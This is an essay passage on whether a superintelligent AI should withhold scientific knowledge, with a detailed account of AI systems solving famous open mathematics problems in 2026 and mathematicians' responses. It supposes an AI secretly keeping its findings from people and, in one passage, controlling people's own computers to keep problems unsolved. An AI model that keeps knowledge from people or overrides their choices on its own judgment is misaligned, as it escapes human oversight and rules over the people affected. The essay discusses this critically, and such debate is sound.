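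Partly because of such cases, American law has since 2007 required sponsors to post the results of most drug trials on a public website, normally within a year of collecting the main data, though they can delay this for drugs not yet approved. The European Union has a similar rule. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, makes it a duty to publish negative results as well as positive ones.

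An AI could obey these rules and still leave most of the biology to people, because it would have to publish what happened to the patients but not why. However, the rules apply only to trials on people, so an AI that tested its drugs on simulated patients might not have to publish anything. Lawmakers would probably want to extend this duty to any result relevant to a treatment's safety, regardless of how the AI obtained it.

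Article 15 of the UN's International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, adopted in 1966, recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The UN committee that interprets the covenant said in 2020 that these benefits include scientific knowledge itself as well as products such as vaccines. On that reading, a population with perfect medicine but no access to the science behind it would not fully enjoy this right.

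But the committee also reads the article as protecting people's right to take part in scientific research. Someone who wants to leave discoveries to people could argue that an AI that publishes everything leaves them little to take part in. I don't think this argument is strong enough to defeat the right to knowledge, since people can work on a question whose answer is in print, as students do every day, but can't read an answer that a machine has hidden. (The covenant binds states, not machines or companies, and the United States has signed it without ratifying it.)

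A deeper objection is that a machine that decides what people may know rules over them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is kind and never uses the power. A benevolent AI that kept biological knowledge to itself would have this kind of power. People couldn't complain about a particular decision, because they wouldn't know what the AI was keeping from them.

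The reply that silence isn't interference is less convincing for an AI than for a chemist. A chemist with many equals can keep a notebook private without controlling anyone, because other chemists can still do the experiments. But everyone would depend on an AI that has most of the world's knowledge and treats their illnesses, and that kind of dependence is why we expect more openness from a doctor than from a stranger.

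A better reply is that people could make the decision themselves. A parliament could list the questions it wants the AI to leave alone, and change the list whenever it liked. Heidari and Mohseni similarly demand that accountable people choose the research questions. Some people already choose not to know things. When James Watson let scientists publish his genome in 2008, he asked them to leave out one gene, because a version of it raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Other geneticists soon pointed out that they could infer his version from the DNA around it. Watson chose only for himself, but a parliament that voted to leave memory unexplained would also be choosing for the minority who wanted to know.

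### Disclosure on request

An AI could respect that minority by giving its answers only when somebody asked. People would then not be under its rule in Pettit's sense, or at least would be much less so, and those who enjoyed the search could choose not to ask.

The wartime patent system had a limited version of this. Inventors could petition to share a secret invention with particular people if they stated the purpose and vouched for their reliability. Contractors in Vannevar Bush's research programme could also ask permission to tell others, especially military suppliers. Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations of those contractors' inventions. Limited sharing may be the reason, but the contractors also had the government as a customer, which gave them more reason to continue their work.

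In biology, the main difficulty is that one person's question can spoil the mystery for everyone. If someone asks how synapses store a memory and posts the answer, nobody else can discover it. The AI could make people promise to keep its answers private, but then it would be silencing people as the secrecy orders did, which is worse than keeping quiet itself. Even scientists who would rather work things out might feel they had to ask, because a rival who asked could publish within days what they hoped to discover in ten years. I suspect that in any field with careers or money at stake, disclosure on request would turn into full disclosure within a few years.

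People also have to know what to ask. Doctors wouldn't think to ask about a side effect that nobody suspected, so the AI would have to volunteer anything that affected a patient's safety. For everything else, it could publish a list of the subjects it had answers on, without giving the answers. Researchers would then know which problems are solvable, but critics could also see how much the AI was holding back.

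Time limits might work better than requests. The wartime orders had no expiry date, but under a 1951 law each order lapses after a year unless the agency that asked for it renews it, and inventors can appeal. Orders have become much rarer. Gross reports 1,171 among 5.8 million applications from 2005 to 2015, about one in 5,000. Each finding an AI withholds could likewise become public after a fixed period unless a human panel voted to extend the secrecy.

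The panel would have to see the findings to judge them, so a few people would know the answers while their colleagues were still searching. Cocks was in that position for 24 years. He told Chalkdust that it was "a bit awkward really" when academics he had worked with asked him about the rumours.

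## Mathematics in 2026, when AI began solving the open problems

Mathematics is the basic science in which AI has gone furthest ahead of people. Research in it needs no patients and hardly any instruments, and a computer can check a proof even if nobody understands it. A restrained superintelligence could leave most of mathematics to people without letting anyone die. AI companies worked on it anyway in 2026, so mathematicians have been among the first scientists to see machines solve their most famous problems.

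### What AI proved

Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and 35 in 2025, enough for a gold medal. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that in 2020 Christian Szegedy extrapolated from chess and Go to predict that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Mathematicians took the prediction as a joke, but it now looks too cautious.

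The First Proof project tested four AI systems, using models available in late May 2026, on ten research problems whose solutions nobody had posted online. Referees accepted at least one system's solution to seven of the problems, with minor corrections at most. Each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars, according to the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) in *Mathematics in the age of AI*.

That summer Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, if you can reverse a certain kind of polynomial map near every point, you can reverse it everywhere. As Weinreich (2026) points out in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, the counterexample is easy to check by hand, but it's much harder to see where it came from. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists other results, including one on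 Ramsey numbers. Suppose you join every pair of points in a group with a coloured line. With two colours, six points are enough to guarantee a single-colour triangle, and with three colours you need 17. AI proved that the number of points needed grows faster than any exponential as you add colours.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**

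Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and **f** any outside force, such as stirring. A second equation, ∇·**u** = 0, means the fluid can't be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof that a smooth flow always stays smooth, or for an example in which it doesn't. On 8 September OpenAI published such an example, in which a smooth force drives the fluid's speed to infinity in a finite time. Thousands of AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI to prove that the speed can become infinite in a finite time with no outside force, according to Tao's blog.

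On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. On 26 October the company proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), says physicists already knew this from experiment.

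The most famous result came last. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

The sum gives an answer only for some complex numbers *s*, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to all the others except 1. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and Riemann guessed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. These zeros control how regularly the prime numbers occur. If he was right, then for any *x* above a few thousand, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by less than (√*x* ln *x*)/(8π). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴, so the estimate there would be off by less than one part in eight billion.

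One of OpenAI's October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. On 20 November Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the full hypothesis, and two groups of specialists confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than 23 working years. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, people have verified the proof but don't yet understand it.

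Most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, and many had proved theorems that assume it. They mainly wanted to know why it is true. Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas people had toyed with, but the full proof looked completely different at first glance. Mathematicians may therefore find new ideas in it, much as biologists found mTOR by working backwards from rapamycin.

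### Tao on what problems are for

Tao's essay began as a lecture in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He argues that solving problems used to advance the other goals of mathematics too. To solve a hard problem, someone often had to invent a technique, which others then learned, taught and used elsewhere. Counting solved problems was therefore a reasonable way to measure progress. Tao expects this to change because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it.

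Tao describes five stages in the life of a proof. Someone finds it, someone checks it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI greatly speeds up finding proofs and, with languages like Lean, checking them. It can't do much to help people absorb them faster, so proofs will accumulate faster than people can absorb them.

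Tao also thinks a proof can be too well written. People usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful step, which show readers where to slow down. Tao learned to think like Jean Bourgain by working through Bourgain's difficult papers. An AI may make the hard steps read as smoothly as the routine ones.

His rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give an expert talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has checked it.

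Tao has also warned that companies are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted by Willison on 9 September 2026). In a post on 3 September, he had used Navier–Stokes as his example. He feared that a company might solve it by a huge private search, and that an AI solution might arrive in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances", according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September.

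The comparison with mining is imperfect, because every proof raises new questions and there are infinitely many to ask. But good problems are scarcer than questions. A good one is hard enough to force people to think of something new and attractive enough to keep them trying.

A single gifted person can have a similar effect. In the 1970s William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalled people advising students to avoid the field because he was cleaning it out, though he thought plenty of interesting questions remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought, and the field flourished. His experience suggests that a much stronger mathematician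 can help a field by explaining more and solving less, which is encouraging for a restrained superintelligence.

Mathematicians could also mark some open problems as needing an analysis as well as an answer. A bare proof of the Riemann hypothesis would then earn little credit until someone extracted the ideas from it. But a company could still publish the answer and take away much of the reason to look for it. AI is also getting better at analysis. In another post on Planet Musings, an anonymous early-career mathematician writes that GPT already explains proofs extremely well, so mathematicians can't rely on exposition to keep them useful.

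### Rules, refusal and welcome

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June, before most of these results. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and it has more than 2,600 signatures. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work and take responsibility for errors, but leaves them free to decide whether to use AI. It also warns that companies may favour questions that suit their machines over those that experts consider important, and suggests that protecting mathematicians' values may be worth some delay in results.

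The tone changed after the Navier–Stokes announcement. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, released a declaration that Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao regretted that they had consulted less widely than the Leiden group, but thought the matter too urgent to wait. The medallists called problem-solving a tool for reaching understanding and warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground", according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They also pointed out that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work.

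Max Weinreich goes much further and wants mathematicians to refuse AI altogether. He argues that the practice of mathematics matters more to mathematicians than the solutions, just as an athlete's job is to play well and not only to win. He thinks mathematicians come to understand a proof by writing it themselves. He fears that people who pass on AI proofs with AI explanations will be like a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is certain to win one game or draw both, but the result means nothing. Weinreich proposes that departments reserve jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI. His draft led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September.

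The computer scientist Boaz Barak replies in *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory) that nobody who cares about applications can ignore a discovery just because a machine made it. It's also unclear how a mathematician could avoid AI for long, since AI-free papers might have to avoid citing any theorem that AI proved. Barak expects people to keep up by inventing better abstractions, as they did when they condensed centuries of physics into an undergraduate course.

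Others are more welcoming. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), a March essay, urges mathematicians to "own" AI and use it to do better the kind of mathematics they already love. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), points out that mathematicians already accept some proofs that no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which many people wrote over thousands of pages. Nguyen thinks groups of mathematicians will learn to interpret AI proofs in the same way. But because people wrote the classification, someone understood each part at the time. Nobody has yet had that understanding of the whole of Alpöge's 17 million lines.

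Young mathematicians face a more immediate uncertainty about their careers. The anonymous writer has solved enough open problems with GPT to submit ten papers in a semester, which they consider absurd, and they don't know what research will now earn tenure. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, has stopped taking graduate students because he can't promise them a research career. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Bumiller writes that Tao fears some young people will lose years of work.

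### How a rumour started a race

The events before the Navier–Stokes announcement show why several developers would find it hard to hold back. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent months extending a method devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In August, with a lot of help from AI, they proved that the related Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They wanted several weeks to make the machine's proof readable. But by early September, a rumour was spreading that Anthropic had solved a major problem.

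Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of starting on Navier–Stokes after hearing of this work and copying the pair's unusual approach. OpenAI denies having had any access to the work. Both sides published on 8 September, and Buckmaster apologized for the quality of his own papers, blaming outside pressure. Whether or not OpenAI copied the approach, the rush made the published explanations worse.

Companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. The mathematician Michael Harris, quoted in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), describes "a competition to the death" in which the companies use mathematics to attract investment. If one company left a famous problem for people to solve, a rival might solve it with AI anyway and get the publicity. According to Strassler, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same computer science result at about the same time in October.

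Suppose each of five developers has a 90% chance of leaving a particular problem alone. If they decide independently, the chance that all five leave it alone is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 20 developers, it falls to 12%. In practice, a rumour would lower the chance further, because a developer that expects someone else to publish has less reason to wait.

Tao worries that mathematicians will now stop sharing promising ideas. Barak recalls a precedent from sixteenth-century Italy, where mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their best formulas secret. People who work in secret can't build on one another's ideas, so those who most want human mathematics to survive would damage it by hiding their work.

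A single restrained superintelligence would have no rivals to beat or investors to impress, so a mathematician could tell it about a half-finished project without fearing that it would finish first. It might even introduce two people who were stuck on different halves of the same problem.

A superintelligence that withheld its answers to problems reserved for people would still have to deal with everyone else's AI. A curious student with an ordinary model could solve a reserved problem in an afternoon and post the answer. To prevent that, the superintelligence would have to control what people do with their own computers, which is far more intrusive than withholding its own answers. People could instead agree not to publish machine solutions to certain problems, much as film critics avoid giving away endings. Such an agreement would probably survive some cheating if the problem was obscure,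 but a solution to a famous one would spread across the internet within an hour.

### Does a discovery keep its value when a machine has the answer?

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagines a utopia where machines meet every need and there is nothing left to find out. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to hit it with a club. One of Suits's utopians wants to do science without looking up the available answers. He is playing a game too, like someone who does a crossword without turning to the solution.

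Suits thought that playing games could be the ideal life, but his Grasshopper foresees that many people couldn't bear it. They would persuade themselves that solved problems needed solving again, and eventually ban the machines. Weinreich's campaign looks a little like this, but he openly values the practice more than the solutions, so he doesn't need to deceive himself about whether the solutions exist.

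The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a good reason to think rediscovery keeps much of its value. In *Achievement* (2015), she argues that an achievement is a difficult process in which someone competently brings about a result, and that much of its value comes from the difficulty. Climbing a mountain is an achievement even if a helicopter could land on top. By the same reasoning, a student who proves a hard theorem alone has achieved something, even if a machine proved it first.

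Understanding is also hard to get from someone else. If a machine tells you that the Riemann hypothesis is true, you can believe it at once, but you have to follow the reasons yourself to know why. Mathematicians have always valued new proofs of old results. In 1896, two mathematicians proved the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how common primes are. Half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that avoided the advanced methods used in the first ones. Selberg won a Fields Medal in 1950 partly for this work.

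But Selberg and Erdős found a proof that nobody had. If a superintelligence already had every interesting proof, their successors would add only to human understanding. Mathematicians who learn that someone else has solved their problem are usually dismayed, and most drop it instead of carrying on for the exercise. If the process were all that mattered, they wouldn't mind so much. Some of the dismay is about jobs and prizes, which a rich society could hand out differently, but some surely comes from wanting to give others something they didn't have. The physicist Matt von Hippel, also on Planet Musings, describes mathematicians who wanted accomplishments of their own and now feel that someone could overtake them on a whim.

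So once a machine proof is published, people lose the chance to contribute the answer but keep most of the chance to understand it. That might be enough for someone like Thurston, who saw human understanding as the real product of mathematics, but it wouldn't be for someone who hoped to be the first to know.

A superintelligence that kept its proof secret would leave both kinds of mathematician better off, as GCHQ's silence did for the people who rediscovered public-key cryptography, though the mathematicians might feel cheated if they found out. It would be better still if the superintelligence never looked for the proof, even if it was able to find it. A person who found the proof would then add to what anyone or anything knew, and Bostrom's scarce ignorance would be real rather than pretended for people's benefit.

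### Why biology and geoscience are different

An AI can decline to look for a mathematical proof because its other work seldom depends on it. Forecasters used the Navier–Stokes equations for decades without knowing whether solutions could blow up, and OpenAI's specially designed force is unlikely to improve flood warnings. In medicine, an AI couldn't always avoid answering questions in basic science.

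There are exceptions in mathematics. Barak recalls that in 1940 G. H. Hardy saw no use for number theory in war, but people later built public-key cryptography on it. An AI that stayed out of number theory entirely might miss a weakness in that cryptography that criminals could exploit.

Delay also does much less harm in mathematics than in medicine. The Riemann hypothesis went 167 years without a proof, and nobody died as a result. So the Leiden group can reasonably suggest accepting slower results for the sake of human values, but a hospital couldn't suggest that to a patient with cancer.

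Machines can't check theories about nature the way they check proofs. Strassler points out that an AI might invent seven theories of quantum gravity, but without experiments nobody would know which one describes our universe. A program like Lean can't certify a theory of memory or earthquakes either, because someone has to test it on brains or faults. With good enough robots, an AI could run the laboratories too, but cells would still take days to grow and a large fault might not move for centuries. Biologists and geologists would probably have more time than mathematicians did to absorb each result before the next one arrived.

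Competition might also work differently in biology. Weinreich suggests that companies started with mathematics partly because theorems have no immediate cash value, so they can give them away as advertising. A company that discovered the cause of Alzheimer's disease could sell a drug based on it, and might keep the biology secret for as long as possible to protect its profits. Biologists would then have plenty left to discover, but only because of that secrecy.
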